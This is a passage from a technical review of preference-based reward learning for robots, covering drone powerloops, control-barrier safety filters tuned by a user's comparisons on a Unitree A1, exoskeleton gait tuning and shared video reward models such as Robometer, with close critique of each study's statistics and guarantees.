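where Φ is the cumulative normal curve, which has much the same S shape as the logistic one. Suppose A totals 3 and B totals 1. If both clips have a spread of 1, the probability is 0.92. If both have a spread of 3, it falls to 0.68, and an answer that goes the other way adds 1.1 to the loss instead of 2.5. A surprising answer about clips that the networks score inconsistently therefore changes them less.

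This spread is a poor guide to how far to trust the reward. Adding the squares of the spreads at individual moments assumes that the errors are independent from one moment to the next. A clip has about 60 moments, so a spread of 0.05 at each gives 0.39 for the clip. If a network's errors all go in the same direction throughout the manoeuvre, they add up directly, and the clip's spread should be 3. The fitting procedure also pushes the average spread in the comparison data towards a fixed target of 0.05, so engineers can't use that average to judge whether 1,000 comparisons were enough. They can still see which moments are more uncertain.

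During policy training, the reward for each moment is the average score plus a random amount that is never negative:

training reward = average score + |X|

X comes from a normal distribution centred on zero, with the networks' spread as its standard deviation. On average this adds 0.8 times the spread, so the drone gets more reward for manoeuvres on which the networks' predictions differ. It performs these manoeuvres more often, so they appear in the clips, and the annotator's answers help to reduce the differences. Liang, Shu and colleagues (2022) had introduced a similar bonus for simulated arms in *Reward Uncertainty for Exploration in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*. Powerloops need exploration because simulated drones often get stuck after an initial half-flip. Before each refit, Merk and colleagues also reset the network that had predicted the newest answers worst.

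### What the 88.4% measures

The table gives the average score under the hand-written reward, with the standard deviation across three training runs. Each of the last three rows adds one component to the row above.

| Training method | Drone powerloop | Simulated walker |
|---|---|---|
| Directly on the hand-written reward | 432 ± 191 | 931 ± 12 |
| Preference PPO | 239 ± 158 | 719 ± 9 |
| With uncertainty in the fit | 281 ± 187 | 778 ± 66 |
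| With the bonus as well | 154 ± 174 | 829 ± 56 |
| With resetting as well (the full method) | 382 ± 81 | 815 ± 43 |

On the drone, the full method reached 88.4% of what direct training achieved, against 55.2% for Preference PPO. But there were only three runs and the results varied widely, so the gap of 143 points between the two preference methods is about 1.4 standard errors, which chance could easily produce. The evidence for the bonus is also mixed, since it raised the walker's score but nearly halved the drone's until the team added resetting.

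The formula is also a doubtful standard for judging the policies. Leaving out ties, the annotator and the formula agreed on only 60.7% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. The annotator had written the formula, so unfamiliarity with the task can't explain the gap. The 88.4% shows that the method can recover much of a formula from that formula's own answers. But because the annotator disagreed with the formula on about four pairs in ten, a policy that scored 100% might still loop in a way the annotator dislikes, and one that scored 60% might look better. The policy trained on human answers has no comparable score, because no formula expresses what the annotator wanted.

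Merk and colleagues take the disagreement as evidence against hand-written rewards, since people judge a manoeuvre by its smoothness, timing and overall look. That is plausible, but some of the disagreement may come from the annotator being inconsistent. The program chose a large share of the pairs because its networks' predictions for them differed, and such pairs are often hard to judge. Asking the annotator to judge some pairs twice would help separate the two explanations.

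### What the flights measured

The real drone weighs 220 grams, and its rotors can produce 6.5 times the thrust it needs to hover. Policies from four kinds of training flew continuous powerloops on it: direct training on the formula, Preference PPO with synthetic labels, the full method with synthetic labels, and the full method with human answers. The team also taught a vertical figure-of-eight from human answers alone, without changing any settings, and the real drone flew that too.

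The evidence for these results is photographs of successful flights. Merk and colleagues don't say how many flights, crashes or abandoned attempts there were. They also don't report how closely the drone followed its simulated path, how it coped with wind or a low battery, or how close it came to anything around it. One person gave all the human preference labels and also chose which saved version of the human-trained policy to fly. For the policies trained on synthetic labels, the team flew the version that scored best in simulation. They leave the use of independent raters to future work.

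The policy trained with Preference PPO also flew on the real drone, despite its much lower average in simulation, so the flights give no reason to prefer the new method on hardware. They are better evidence that the simulator works, which uses data to correct a simple propeller model. The reward model was used only in training and never scored a real flight.

Like joint torques in the MuJoCo tasks, the drone's energy use and exact rotation rates don't show on video. The reward formula penalises jerky commands directly, but a policy trained on human comparisons is penalised for them only if the jerkiness is visible.

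Even when reward learning works well, an inaccurate simulator can cause failure on the real robot. In *FLoRA*, Marta, Holk and colleagues (2025) trained a seven-jointed arm in simulation to close a drawer slowly. The real drawer's spring behaved differently from the simulated one, and none of the three methods they tried could fully close the real drawer. The best method pushed it an average of 2.6 centimetres over six attempts.

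### Rewarding uncertainty or avoiding it

Suppose a familiar loop averages a score of 10 with a spread of 1, while a dive close to the floor averages 8 with a spread of 6. With the bonus, the loop scores 10.8 and the dive 12.8, so the policy practises the dive. Under a cautious method that subtracts the same amounts, the loop scores 9.2 and the dive 3.2.

After a bad dive in a simulator, the drone can be reset and the annotator gets an informative clip. The same dive with a real drone can destroy it or hurt somebody before anyone has compared any clips. *OHP-RL* (2026), which trains a physical arm, lists unstable contacts, stress on the hardware and irreversible failures as the risks of unsafe exploration. It has a person step in when the arm behaves badly and treats each intervention as a preference. This lets the person stop bad behaviour as it happens if they react quickly enough, which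 they often couldn't at a drone's speed.

In *UBP2*, Nabail, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested which kinds of uncertainty are worth exploring. Their program plans ahead using learned models, with bonuses for uncertainty about the reward, the robot's motion and the long-term value of a situation. It also favours asking about clips that look both promising and uncertain. Over ten simulated arm tasks, its success rate averaged 76.1% across training, compared with 62.6% for the same planner without these additions. Removing only the motion bonus lowered the average to 69.8%, and removing only the rule for choosing questions lowered it to 69.3%. The reward bonus was the least useful addition on these tasks, as removing it alone lowered the average only to 75.5%.

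UBP2 stops exploring once its budget of comparisons runs out, which makes sense because no new comparisons can then resolve a disagreement. The drone method as published keeps its bonus for uncertain behaviour until training ends, so the policy that flies has learned partly from that bonus. Finishing training on the average score alone, or on the average minus the spread, seems a sensible precaution, but Merk and colleagues did not test it.

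### Fifty labels instead of 500

An afternoon of labelling is practical for one manoeuvre, but less so for every new task, user and machine. *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, by Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues at Apple, reduces the number of labels needed by making the reward model learn how the robot moves. One part of the network turns each situation and command into a list of numbers. It trains on every recorded step, without labels, to predict the corresponding list for the next situation, so it can learn that two commands have similar effects without anyone comparing them. The comparisons are needed mainly to train a simple final layer that turns the list into a reward.

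The study added this to PEBBLE, a widely used online method, and used error-free synthetic labels and ten runs per task. In the table, a score of 1 means that performance, averaged over all of training, matched that of a policy trained on the true reward.

| Task | Ordinary, 50 labels | Learning motion, 50 labels | Ordinary, 500 labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 0.21 | 0.66 | 0.74 |
| Four-legged robot | 0.38 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
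| Half-cheetah | 0.35 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

According to the study's summary, 50 labels gave the same performance as 500 on all three tasks. By this measure, that was true only for the four-legged robot, though the gain over ordinary training with 50 labels was large on all three. A different way of training the prediction did better on the half-cheetah (0.70) but worse than the ordinary method on the four-legged robot (0.31).

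Arm tasks needed far more labels. With 2,500 labels, the best version scored 0.49 at pressing a button and 0.21 at sweeping an object into a hole, compared with 0.37 and 0.15 for ordinary training. The version in the table collapsed on both tasks. The study also tested Liang and colleagues' disagreement bonus, which helped on some tasks and hurt on others. The average score across five tasks and two label budgets was 0.46 with or without the bonus.

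### Moving the trials into a learned simulator

The Zurich team started with a good simulator. Where none exists, a robot can learn one from its own recordings. In *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning Using Learned Dynamics Models*, Liu, Datta and colleagues (2023) first train a network to predict the next situation from the current one and a command. A planner then uses this model to simulate many command sequences, keeps those with the highest predicted reward, and draws new sequences similar to them, repeating the process several times. The rejected early sequences and the better late ones provide varied clips to compare, so the robot doesn't have to perform a dangerous motion for someone to reject it.

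The method was tested on a simplified itch-scratching arm with 80 comparisons. It earned an average reward of −26.9 after 8 trials of policy training, while PEBBLE earned −46.1 after 100. But learning the simulator had already taken 2,500 exploratory trials, compared with 150 for PEBBLE, bringing the totals to 2,508 and 250.

The learned simulator compares better with PEBBLE if many people use the same robot, because they can share one model of its motion while each teaches it a different reward. On these figures, the simulator would save trials from the 11th user if PEBBLE had to repeat its exploration for each person, and from the 26th if it didn't.

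For the scratching arm, a separate policy collected exploratory trials by seeking out unfamiliar situations, which would be too dangerous to allow next to a real person's arm. Errors in the learned simulator are also a problem, because the planner may find motions that work only in that simulator. Liu and colleagues ran everything in simulation, with a synthetic rater that made no errors and skipped pairs that were too close to call. They leave noisy answers and real users to later work.

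### Which pairs are worth asking about

A program can also need fewer labels if it chooses more informative pairs of clips for the rater to compare. One rule in Lee and colleagues' benchmark picks the pairs with the highest entropy, meaning those for which the reward model's prediction is closest to 50-50. A prediction can be close to 50-50 because the model has learned too little or because the clips are equally good. In the second case the rater's answer is random, and the model learns almost nothing from it.

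Information gain separates the two cases. Let H(p) be the entropy of a prediction p, in bits:

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

gain = H(average prediction) − average of H(each model's prediction)

If three reward models predict probabilities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 that a person will prefer clip A in a pair, their average is 0.5, which has an entropy of 1 bit. Their individual entropies are 0.47, 1 and 0.47 bits, which average 0.65, so the expected information gain is 0.35 bits. If all three models predict 0.5 for another pair, the average is again 0.5 but the expected gain is zero. The entropy rule treats the two pairs as equally useful because it uses only the entropy of the average.

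The choice of rule can determine whether training works. When Nabail and colleagues replaced their rule with the entropy rule on a door-opening task, average success fell from about 70% to 0.1%.

Three models give a crude estimate of the gain, and training hundreds would take too long. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* tracks uncertainty in a small number of directions in which the network's weights can vary, and can generate as many plausible reward models as needed. Like most such programs, it picks questions from a pool of recorded clips. If no recording shows the spoon behind the head or the drone near the floor, no rule for choosing questions can select a question about it.

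*PrefO2O* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reuses human comparisons from earlier tasks so that people don't have to compare clips from a new one. It matches pairs of clips from the new task to earlier pairs with a similar pattern of differences and gives them the same answers, with less weight where the match is uncertain. On benchmarks of robot manipulation and locomotion, policies trained this way matched or beat policies trained on real human feedback, and did substantially better than earlier transfer methods. The method assumes that people judge related tasks by similar standards, such as preferring efficient motion and stable handling of objects. The earlier comparisons also won't cover a hazard that appears only in the new task.

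### Forgetting the original task

Changing the style of a working robot with only a few labels risks damaging the skill it already has. Marta and colleagues took a simulated arm that could close a drawer and gave it 200 synthetic comparisons favouring an approach from the right. After they refitted the whole reward model to these comparisons, it gave high scores in only a narrow range of situations. The policy learned to avoid the left but could push the table instead of the drawer. The new comparisons covered only the side of approach, so they did not preserve what the model had learned about closing the drawer.

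Their remedy leaves the original network unchanged and adds a small trained correction to each layer. A layer with 256 inputs and 256 outputs has 65,536 weights. Its correction is the product of a 256-by-16 matrix and a 16-by-256 matrix, which together have 8,192 trainable values. The correction starts at zero, so the adapted reward is at first identical to the old one.

With 200 labels, the corrected model kept more of the drawer-closing skill than the refitted one (a return of 3,576 against 2,971) but followed the new style less well (−94 against −18). With 400 labels, the corrected model was better at both. Mixing the original comparisons back in while refitting also helped on several tasks, though a team adapting someone else's robot may not have those comparisons.

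In the most informative test, Spot, a four-legged robot made by Boston Dynamics, had to follow a person while staying on one side. A program supplied the preferences, and each method had 20 trials.

| Method | Followed the person | Near-collisions | Average final distance from the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small correction | 65% | 10% | 0.59 m |
| SURF, which adds automatically labelled pairs | 75% | 40% | 1.13 m |
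| Refitting the whole reward model | 10% | 20% | 0.61 m |

The method with the highest success rate also had the most near-collisions, 8 in 20 trials. The small correction had 2, the lowest count of the three policies. With so few trials, chance alone would produce a gap that large about 6% of the time. Marta and colleagues counted a near-collision whenever Spot's built-in collision avoidance overrode the learned policy.

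## Walking robots tuned by preference inside a safety filter

Spot's built-in collision avoidance could override the learned policy, as a safety filter does. A safety filter changes a policy's command as little as possible to keep the robot within a stated safe set. Someone still has to decide how cautious the filter should be, because too much caution can keep the robot from ever getting past the first obstacle, while too little can let a small slip become a collision.

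In *Safety-Aware Preference-Based Learning for Safety-Critical Control*, Cosner, Tucker and colleagues (2021) used a person's comparisons to strike this balance on a Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot. They used the comparisons to set four numbers in a filter they had already designed, not to train the robot to walk or navigate.

### Limiting how fast the margin can shrink

The filter needs a number, h, that is positive when the robot is safe and negative when it is not. For each obstacle, Cosner and colleagues used

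h = d − r − ζ cos(angle)

Here d is the distance from the robot to the obstacle's centre, and r is the sum of their radii. The angle is between the robot's heading and the direction to the obstacle, and ζ is a positive constant. The last term makes h smaller when the robot faces the obstacle and larger when it faces away. The safe set contains every position and heading for which h is at least zero.

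A filter that acted only when h reached zero would often act too late. Instead, it limits how fast h may fall:

rate of change of h ≥ −αh

Suppose α is 3. When h is 0.5 metres, it may fall by up to 1.5 metres per second. When h is 0.1 metres, it may fall by up to 0.3 metres per second, and when h is zero, it must not fall. A robot that starts with a margin of 0.5 metres and lets it shrink as fast as the rule allows has 0.025 metres left after one second, or 0.18 metres if α is 1. In both cases h approaches zero without crossing it. If every state has a command that satisfies the rule, h is a control barrier function.

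A larger α lets the robot approach obstacles faster. *Tunable Real-Time Safety Filters via Set-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) describes a similar parameter for filters that work in discrete time steps. At one extreme, the filter only prevents the robot from leaving the safe set at the next step, and at the other, it intervenes early and slows the approach.

On the A1, a simple controller proposes a forward speed and a turning rate that lead towards the goal. Twenty times a second, the filter looks for the command closest to the proposed one that obeys the rule for every obstacle. If the proposed command already obeys the rule, the filter leaves it unchanged. A separate walking controller, running 1,000 times a second, then converts the result into leg movements.

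### Allowing for slips and misplaced obstacles

The rule above works only if the robot moves exactly as commanded and the obstacles are exactly where the cameras place them. Cosner and colleagues added three terms to allow for errors. Let v be the command, made up of forward speed and turning rate, and let G contain the change in h that each unit of speed or turning produces. The full rule is

G·v − φ|G|² − a − b|v| ≥ −αh

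The φ term allows for slips and other differences between the commanded and actual motion. The terms a and b|v| allow for errors in the obstacles' measured positions. The b|v| term grows with the size of the command because a misplaced obstacle has more effect when the robot moves faster.

These terms do not keep h above zero whatever happens, but they limit how far below zero it can go. If the actual motion differs from the command by at most δ, the error can make h fall faster by at most |G|δ. The filter has set aside φ|G|² against this. The shortfall, |G|δ − φ|G|², is greatest when |G| equals δ/(2φ), and its value there is δ²/(4φ). The true rate of change of h is therefore at least −αh − δ²/(4φ). Once h has dropped to −δ²/(4φα), this limit is zero and h can fall no further. The permitted breach of the safe boundary is

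δ²/(4φα)

Raising φ or α reduces the breach, and halving the tracking error cuts it to a quarter. Cosner and colleagues prove that this bound holds when a and b are each at least a worst-case value. They calculate those values from the largest possible measurement error and from how sharply the terms in the rule can change with an obstacle's position.

### Comparisons for performance, labels for safety

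The user chose among ten values of α and eleven each of φ, a and b, which makes 13,310 settings. In each round the robot tried three of them. The user compared the results in pairs to judge performance and separately labelled each setting safe or unsafe.

A statistical model called a Gaussian process turned these answers into an estimated score for each setting, with a standard deviation to show how uncertain the estimate was. It assumes that similar settings have similar scores. The comparisons enter through the same logistic curve as in the Bradley–Terry model. The labels enter through a second one:

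P(labelled unsafe) = 1 / [1 + exp((score − β)/c)]

β is the score that divides safe settings from unsafe ones, and c measures how inconsistent the labels are. Because both kinds of answer feed a single score, the model assumes that every safe setting is better than every unsafe one. Speed therefore can't make up for a collision, as it could under an ordinary summed reward.

To choose the next settings, the program draws a random line through the best setting so far and considers the points on that line and every setting it has already tried. It discards any setting whose estimated score, minus half a standard deviation, is below β. It then draws three random score functions that are plausible given the answers and tries the best remaining setting under each. If the model's estimates are right, every setting it tries has at least a 69% chance of being safe. In tests on an artificial score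 function, averaged over 50 runs, this restriction reduced the number of unsafe settings tried and barely affected how close the search came to the best setting.

A 31% chance of an unsafe trial would be unacceptable near people. Cosner and colleagues accept the risk because they treat an unsafe setting as undesirable, not catastrophic, since any positive values of the four numbers give the filter some robustness. But φ, a and b could all be set to zero, and in the indoor trials the user ended up preferring a setting with b at zero.

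### What the user preferred

The search ran for 30 rounds in simulation, where the team shifted the obstacles' measured positions by 0.1 metres to imitate a camera error. It continued with the real robot for seven rounds in a laboratory and three outdoors on grass, stopping in each place once the user was satisfied. In total, the robot tried 120 settings, about 0.9% of those available.

The table shows the preferred settings and a setting that uses the worst-case values of a and b. The breach is calculated assuming δ = 1. The last column gives the value of h at which the rule stops a robot walking straight at an obstacle. In that case h falls at the robot's forward speed, so the robot can advance only while αh is greater than φ + a.

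| Settings | α | φ | a | b | Permitted breach | Stops when h is |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case | 2 | 0.5 | 0.065 | 0.485 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Preferred in simulation | 3 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.015 | 0.14 | 0.37 |
| Preferred indoors | 4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Preferred outdoors | 5 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.10 |

A δ of 1 is a severe error because it is twice the size of the largest command. The team capped commands at 0.3 metres per second forwards and 0.4 radians per second of turning, which together have a size of 0.5. At δ = 0.1, every breach is a hundred times smaller than at δ = 1, or about 5 millimetres outdoors. A breach also isn't necessarily a collision, because when the robot faces an obstacle, h reaches zero while they are still ζ apart.

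The outdoor setting is still the least protected of the four, although feet presumably slip more on grass than on a laboratory floor. Its φ is a sixth of the indoor value, its permitted breach is five times as large, and it lets the robot come closer before stopping. The user chose it after seeing nine settings outdoors, and could see whether the robot got round the obstacles but not what would have happened with a worse slip. The chosen α was the highest available, so the user might have preferred a higher one.

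*One Filter to Deploy Them All* (Lin, Peng and Bansal, 2024) sets this allowance automatically instead of by human preference. Its filter, which runs on a newer robot, the Unitree Go1, estimates the size of the disturbances from the robot's recent movements and becomes more or less cautious to match. The filter uses a function V, which gives the closest the robot will come to failure if it acts as well as possible while the disturbances are as bad as possible. If the robot starts where V is positive and the disturbances stay within their estimated bounds, the filter keeps it safe. This guarantee requires the exact V, but the robot uses a neural network's prediction of V from laser scans.

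### Why the proven settings did not reach the goal

In simulation, the worst-case settings kept the robot safe, but it made no progress towards its goal. The large value of b is a likely cause. With b at 0.485, the rule treats walking at 0.3 metres per second as though it reduced h by an extra 0.15 metres per second, even if the robot is walking past the obstacle. Once h is small, the rule forbids most movements that would take the robot through a gap.

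Safety filters can have this effect even when they contain no such allowance. Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026) explain in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* that adding a filter to a controller that works well alone can create new resting points, where the robot stops permanently, or loops that it repeats endlessly. They adjust the controller and the filter together to remove such resting points, so far in simulation and for systems whose motion follows linear equations.

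The preferred settings got the robot moving, but the proof does not cover them. It requires both a and b to reach their worst-case values, and the preferred values of b are at least 24 times too small. The user could not choose a large enough b because the range offered stopped at 0.05. The theorem would guarantee the limits on breaches in the table if b were large enough, but those limits are not proven for the robot that walked across the grass.

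In all three preferred settings, a is far above its worst-case estimate, which restores part of the missing allowance. The rule subtracts a + b|v|, and commands cannot exceed 0.5 in size, so a b of 0.485 would subtract at most 0.24. The extra a might make up for that, but Cosner and colleagues don't prove that it does, and the worst-case value of a itself rises with α.

Janwani, Daş and colleagues (2023), in *A Learning-Based Framework for Safe Human-Robot Collaboration*, raise the further objection that the method does not formally account for limits on what the robot can do. If the robot is using the indoor settings and detects an obstacle straight ahead when h is already zero, the rule requires it to back away at 1 metre per second, but Cosner and colleagues had capped its reverse speed at 0.2 metres per second. When no allowed command satisfied the rule, they counted the setting as unsafe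 and used the nearest speed within the limits.

Janwani and colleagues deal with this by working out an escape manoeuvre beforehand, such as stopping or turning as sharply as possible. Their filter lets a robot go only where it could still complete the manoeuvre within its physical limits. A single manoeuvre can restrict the robot more than necessary, so they provide several. A network trained on drivers' choices picks the one that best fits where the driver seems to be going, so the preference affects only which safe option the robot uses.

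The published evidence for the A1 consists of its paths, the lowest value of h in each round, and a video of the final setting in other obstacle layouts. Cosner and colleagues report minor safety violations during the search but no success rate for repeated runs of the final setting. The obstacles stood still, but a safe distance from people must also allow for their movement.

### When the rater wears the robot

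The search method came from work on exoskeletons, powered frames worn on the legs or arms. The wearer can feel forces that are not visible on video. In *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019) tested the method with three able-bodied people in Atalante, a lower-body exoskeleton that has 12 powered joints and lets the wearer walk without crutches. The program chose among 15 step lengths from 8 to 18 centimetres. After each of 20 trials, the wearer compared the latest walk with the previous one and could ask for a longer or shorter step.

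The wearers then tried three step lengths, those with the highest, a middling and the lowest estimated score, without knowing how the program had scored them. All three wearers ranked them in the predicted order, which would happen by chance once in 216 times. The test was easy, though, because it included the best and worst of the range.

*Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) extended this to six numbers, including step length, step duration and the tilt of the pelvis. Ten values for each would give a million combinations. The program considered only one line at a time, so it never had to score more than about 70 combinations at once. Six able-bodied volunteers who had never used an exoskeleton each completed 30 trials in about an hour. They then compared their predicted best gait with four random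 ones, without being told that the test had begun.

Four people preferred the predicted gait all four times, one preferred it three times, and one only once. Together they preferred it in 20 of 24 comparisons, which is unlikely to be luck. The individual results are much weaker evidence, since someone choosing by coin toss would pick the predicted gait all four times about once in 16 attempts. An hour of comparisons had not worked for the person who usually preferred a random gait.

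The volunteers also had different preferences. A measure that favours keeping the body's weight over the supporting foot predicted all of one volunteer's choices but only half of another's. The opposite measure predicted all of the second volunteer's choices.

Every gait came from a library that engineers had computed in advance to be stable, so keeping these wearers upright did not depend on their preferences. The wearers could also start and stop each walk themselves. But none of them had the impairments Atalante is designed for. People with paraplegia may have little feeling in their legs, so they could miss painful pressure that an able-bodied wearer would report at once.

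A hip exoskeleton adds a push at each step as the wearer walks. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Lower-limb Exoskeleton Assistance via Preference-based Bayesian Optimization*, tuned six parameters that set the timing and strength of that push. Five healthy adults each made 20 comparisons at each of three walking speeds, and a session took about 20 minutes. They preferred the tuned assistance to a random alternative 90.7% of the time. They chose the random alternative more often when it was similar to the tuned assistance, so the figure depends heavily on how different the random alternatives were.

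The tuned assistance also reduced the energy people used by about 15% compared with unassisted walking, although only two or three people took part in those tests. As a safeguard, the program could not choose values outside limits that the researchers had fixed before the experiment. The method in *Rapid Online Learning of Hip Exoskeleton Assistance Preferences* (2025) took even less of the wearer's time, with 12 comparisons on a treadmill at a single speed.

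An exoskeleton wearer may prefer different assistance as conditions such as walking speed change. In *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, Baek, Park and Kim (2026) measured this with an ankle exoskeleton at three walking speeds and an elbow exoskeleton under different loads and amounts of prior exercise. Nine healthy adults took part, six in each study. In the ankle study, each person tried 101 kinds of assistance at every speed. As walking speed rose, participants preferred a stronger push that came earlier in the step. For both joints, a person's preferences were on average more alike in similar conditions than in very different ones.

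The researchers then tested whether answers from one condition could reduce the number needed in another. They compared estimates based on five trials per condition with those based on all the data. For the ankle, sharing answers between conditions raised the correlation from 0.644 to 0.720, a level that would otherwise have taken about eight trials per condition. For the elbow, it rose from 0.476 to 0.526. But with 20 trials per condition, sharing made the elbow estimates slightly worse. It also made estimates worse in simulations where preferences in different conditions were largely unrelated. These results come from replaying recorded answers, and nobody has yet shown that sharing helps while a person is wearing the device.

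### A few constants or a whole reward

Tucker, Li and colleagues (2022) distinguish this kind of tuning from reward learning in *POLAR*, their software toolbox for it. Reward learning is used to find a sequence of situations and actions with the highest total score, while tuning is used to find a few values that stay fixed throughout a run. POLAR accepts comparisons, suggested changes and ordered labels such as "bad" and "good". It gives comparisons the most weight because people's suggestions are often wrong. For example, a wearer may ask for a faster gait and then find it uncomfortable.

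Tuning removes the policy training step, which caused the most trouble for the simulated feeding arm and which searched for high scores without a rater watching. Cosner and colleagues' program also picks settings with high estimated scores, but the robot runs each one and the user judges the result before the next round. If a setting's estimated score is wrong, the user finds out as soon as the robot tries it. The user also compares runs of the same controller that the robot will use later, so there is no separate policy that might behave differently.

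Tuning can do much less than a learned reward, however. An engineer must first build a working controller with a few meaningful constants to adjust. Four constants cannot express a preference for keeping well away from a glass vase but passing close to a wall. Tuning them also cannot get a robot to feed somebody or fly a powerloop, which a learned reward might.

Coverage is still a problem, though more for the trial conditions than for the robot's behaviour. Three rounds on one patch of grass test the settings only on that grass, in that weather, with those obstacles. A setting that the user liked there may be too lax on wet leaves, and the comparisons would not reveal it. A minimum value for φ, based on measured slipping, would address this, and the user could then choose among the settings above it.

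### Learning the safe set itself

In all these studies, engineers wrote down what counts as safe. That is feasible for the distance to a box but harder for a task like handling a full cup carefully, so researchers have begun to learn the safe set from people as well.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference* (2026) learns a cost from comparisons between runs and trains a policy to keep it low. It finds that the standard Bradley–Terry model underestimates the cost of dangerous behaviour. As with the κ term in the coverage proofs, near-certain choices show little about the size of a gap, such as how much worse a serious crash is than a scrape, and a limit on total cost depends on that size. The paper changes the formula so that the learned costs can include a few very large values, and it reports better agreement with the true safety requirements. However, it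 assumes that people never make mistakes or contradict themselves.

Most methods of this kind also need to know which judgements concern safety and which concern the task, so Cosner and colleagues asked for them separately. *Implicit Safety Alignment from Crowd Preferences* (2026) tries to do without separate labels, because an ordinary comparison mixes the two kinds of judgement in unknown proportions. Giving separate labels took the user very little effort in the A1 trials, so a robotics team that can ask for them probably should.

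Other filters let the user specify what to avoid while the robot is running. *AnySafe* (2025) takes an image of the unwanted outcome and compares the robot's predicted situations with it. A calibrated threshold sets how similar they must be to count as failures. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) trains a single filter that takes the constraint in words, such as avoiding collisions with a particular object. Both rely on learned networks to recognise the failure and predict where the robot is heading, so even with a clear instruction they do not give the kind of proof that a known h provides.

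A more cautious option is to keep the engineers' safe set and let the user change only how the filter intervenes. In *Learning Personalized Safety Interventions for Haptic Human-Robot Shared Control* (2026), an operator steers a robot with a control that pushes back near obstacles. The operator then replays a run and edits the force at a few moments, and the program adjusts the filter's response to match. In a drone simulator, this brought the forces closer to what the operator asked for. The researchers have not yet run a full user study.

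The clearest guarantee comes from asking people to stop the robot. In *Learning Robot Safety from Sparse Human Feedback using Conformal Prediction* (2025), a person watches a policy run, possibly in simulation, and ends any run that becomes unsafe. The program then marks out a region around the situations where the person intervened. The method guarantees that this region contains at least a fraction 1 − ε of the situations the person would call unsafe, where the team chooses ε.

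In the basic version of the technique, conformal prediction, a team might have one batch of stopped situations for reference and 19 more for calibration. The program measures the distance from each of the 19 to its nearest reference situation. With ε at 0.1, it takes the 18th smallest distance as its radius and flags everything within that radius of a reference situation. A further unsafe situation from the same source then has at least a 90% chance of being flagged. The 2025 paper shows how to use the same stops for both reference and calibration, which helps when there are few of them.

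This guarantee needs no assumption about how people turn rewards into choices, but it covers only dangers that the person recognises, and the flagged region may miss one in ten of those. Flagging every situation would also satisfy the guarantee, but it would make the warning useless. A filter or a person still has to act on the warning to keep the robot safe. If engineers use the warnings to retrain the policy, the new policy will reach different situations, so they need to collect new stops and calibrate again.

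## Reward models shared across many robots and tasks

Most of the teams described so far fitted a reward model or a filter to one task on one robot, so each new task required new comparisons. In the last two years, several groups have instead each trained one large model on recordings from many robots. The model takes a video and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the table", and scores the robot's progress, so an engineer can start on a new task by writing a new instruction.

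### A million recordings without new raters

One such model is Robometer, whose scores led an arm to open the wrong drawers in the tests by Luo and colleagues. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues trained it on about 1.06 million recordings from 21 kinds of robot, plus some videos of people working in kitchens (*ROBOMETER*, 2026). Comparable models had used between 45,000 and 300,000 recordings.

About 80% of the recordings come from collections of expert demonstrations. For these, the training target is simple: progress rises evenly from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. That rule makes no sense for a failed run, where progress can stall or reverse, and paying people to score every frame of every failure would cost too much. The team therefore had software build comparisons from the existing recordings, in three ways:

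- It takes two attempts at the same instruction and marks the more successful one as better.
- It takes videos of two different tasks and one of the two instructions. The video that matches the instruction wins, and the other gets a progress target of zero.
- It takes a successful video and makes a copy in which part of the action runs backwards. The original wins, and the progress targets fall during the reversed part.

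Nobody had to compare clips for this purpose, although some of the success labels rest on scores that people had given earlier.

For a single video, Robometer outputs a progress score for each frame and a probability that the task is complete. For two videos, it also outputs the probability that the first is better. The Bradley–Terry model explains raters' choices by comparing total rewards, and the policy later trains on those same rewards. Robometer instead predicts the comparison with a separate output that processes both videos together, while the policy trains on the progress scores. The comparisons affect those scores only through the network layers that the outputs share.

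### Ranking runs on unfamiliar robots

Liang and colleagues tested Robometer on several hundred recordings from three universities, in scenes that none of the competing models had trained on. Some of the robots were also missing from Robometer's training data.

On successful runs, its progress scores had a correlation of about 0.94 with elapsed time. That is weak evidence of a good reward, since a stopwatch would score 1. A better test is whether the model puts failed, partly successful and successful runs of the same task in the right order. The usual measure is Kendall's tau:

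τ = (pairs in the right order − pairs in the wrong order) / all pairs

Robometer scored 0.64, which means it put about 82% of pairs in the right order if there are no ties. The best competitor, RoboReward, scored 0.50. When trained on progress targets alone, Robometer scored only about 0.3. Adding comparisons raised this to a little over 0.5, and adding failed runs raised it to 0.64. Removing the reversed videos lowered the score to 0.48, the largest drop from removing any one kind of pair, even though the failures in those videos were artificial. A Bradley–Terry version scored only 0.33.

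The comparison output picked the better of two attempts at the same task 82.5% of the time. When the videos showed different tasks, it picked the one that matched the instruction 97.6% of the time. Yet in the drawer tests by Luo and colleagues, Robometer's scores barely distinguished successful runs from runs that opened the wrong drawer. Unrelated tasks are easy to tell apart because they usually involve different objects and motions, but two drawers in the same cabinet differ in little except position.

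Benchmarks for these models can also give conflicting results. RoboRewardBench measures a model's average error when it scores recorded runs from 1 to 5. GPT-5-mini, a general-purpose OpenAI model, had an error of 0.69, lower than the 0.75 of a version of Robometer trained only on RoboReward's data. But on the unfamiliar robots, a method that used GPT-5-mini to estimate progress had a tau of just 0.19. Liang and colleagues attribute the difference to RoboRewardBench's coarse scores and its use of only the final frame. The benchmark also uses existing recordings, so it can't show what happens once a policy is trained to maximize the model's scores.

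### Improving policies that follow instructions

A vision-language-action policy is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into robot commands. It learns mainly by copying demonstrations and often fails in new settings. A shared reward model lets the policy improve through practice without anyone writing a reward for the new task.

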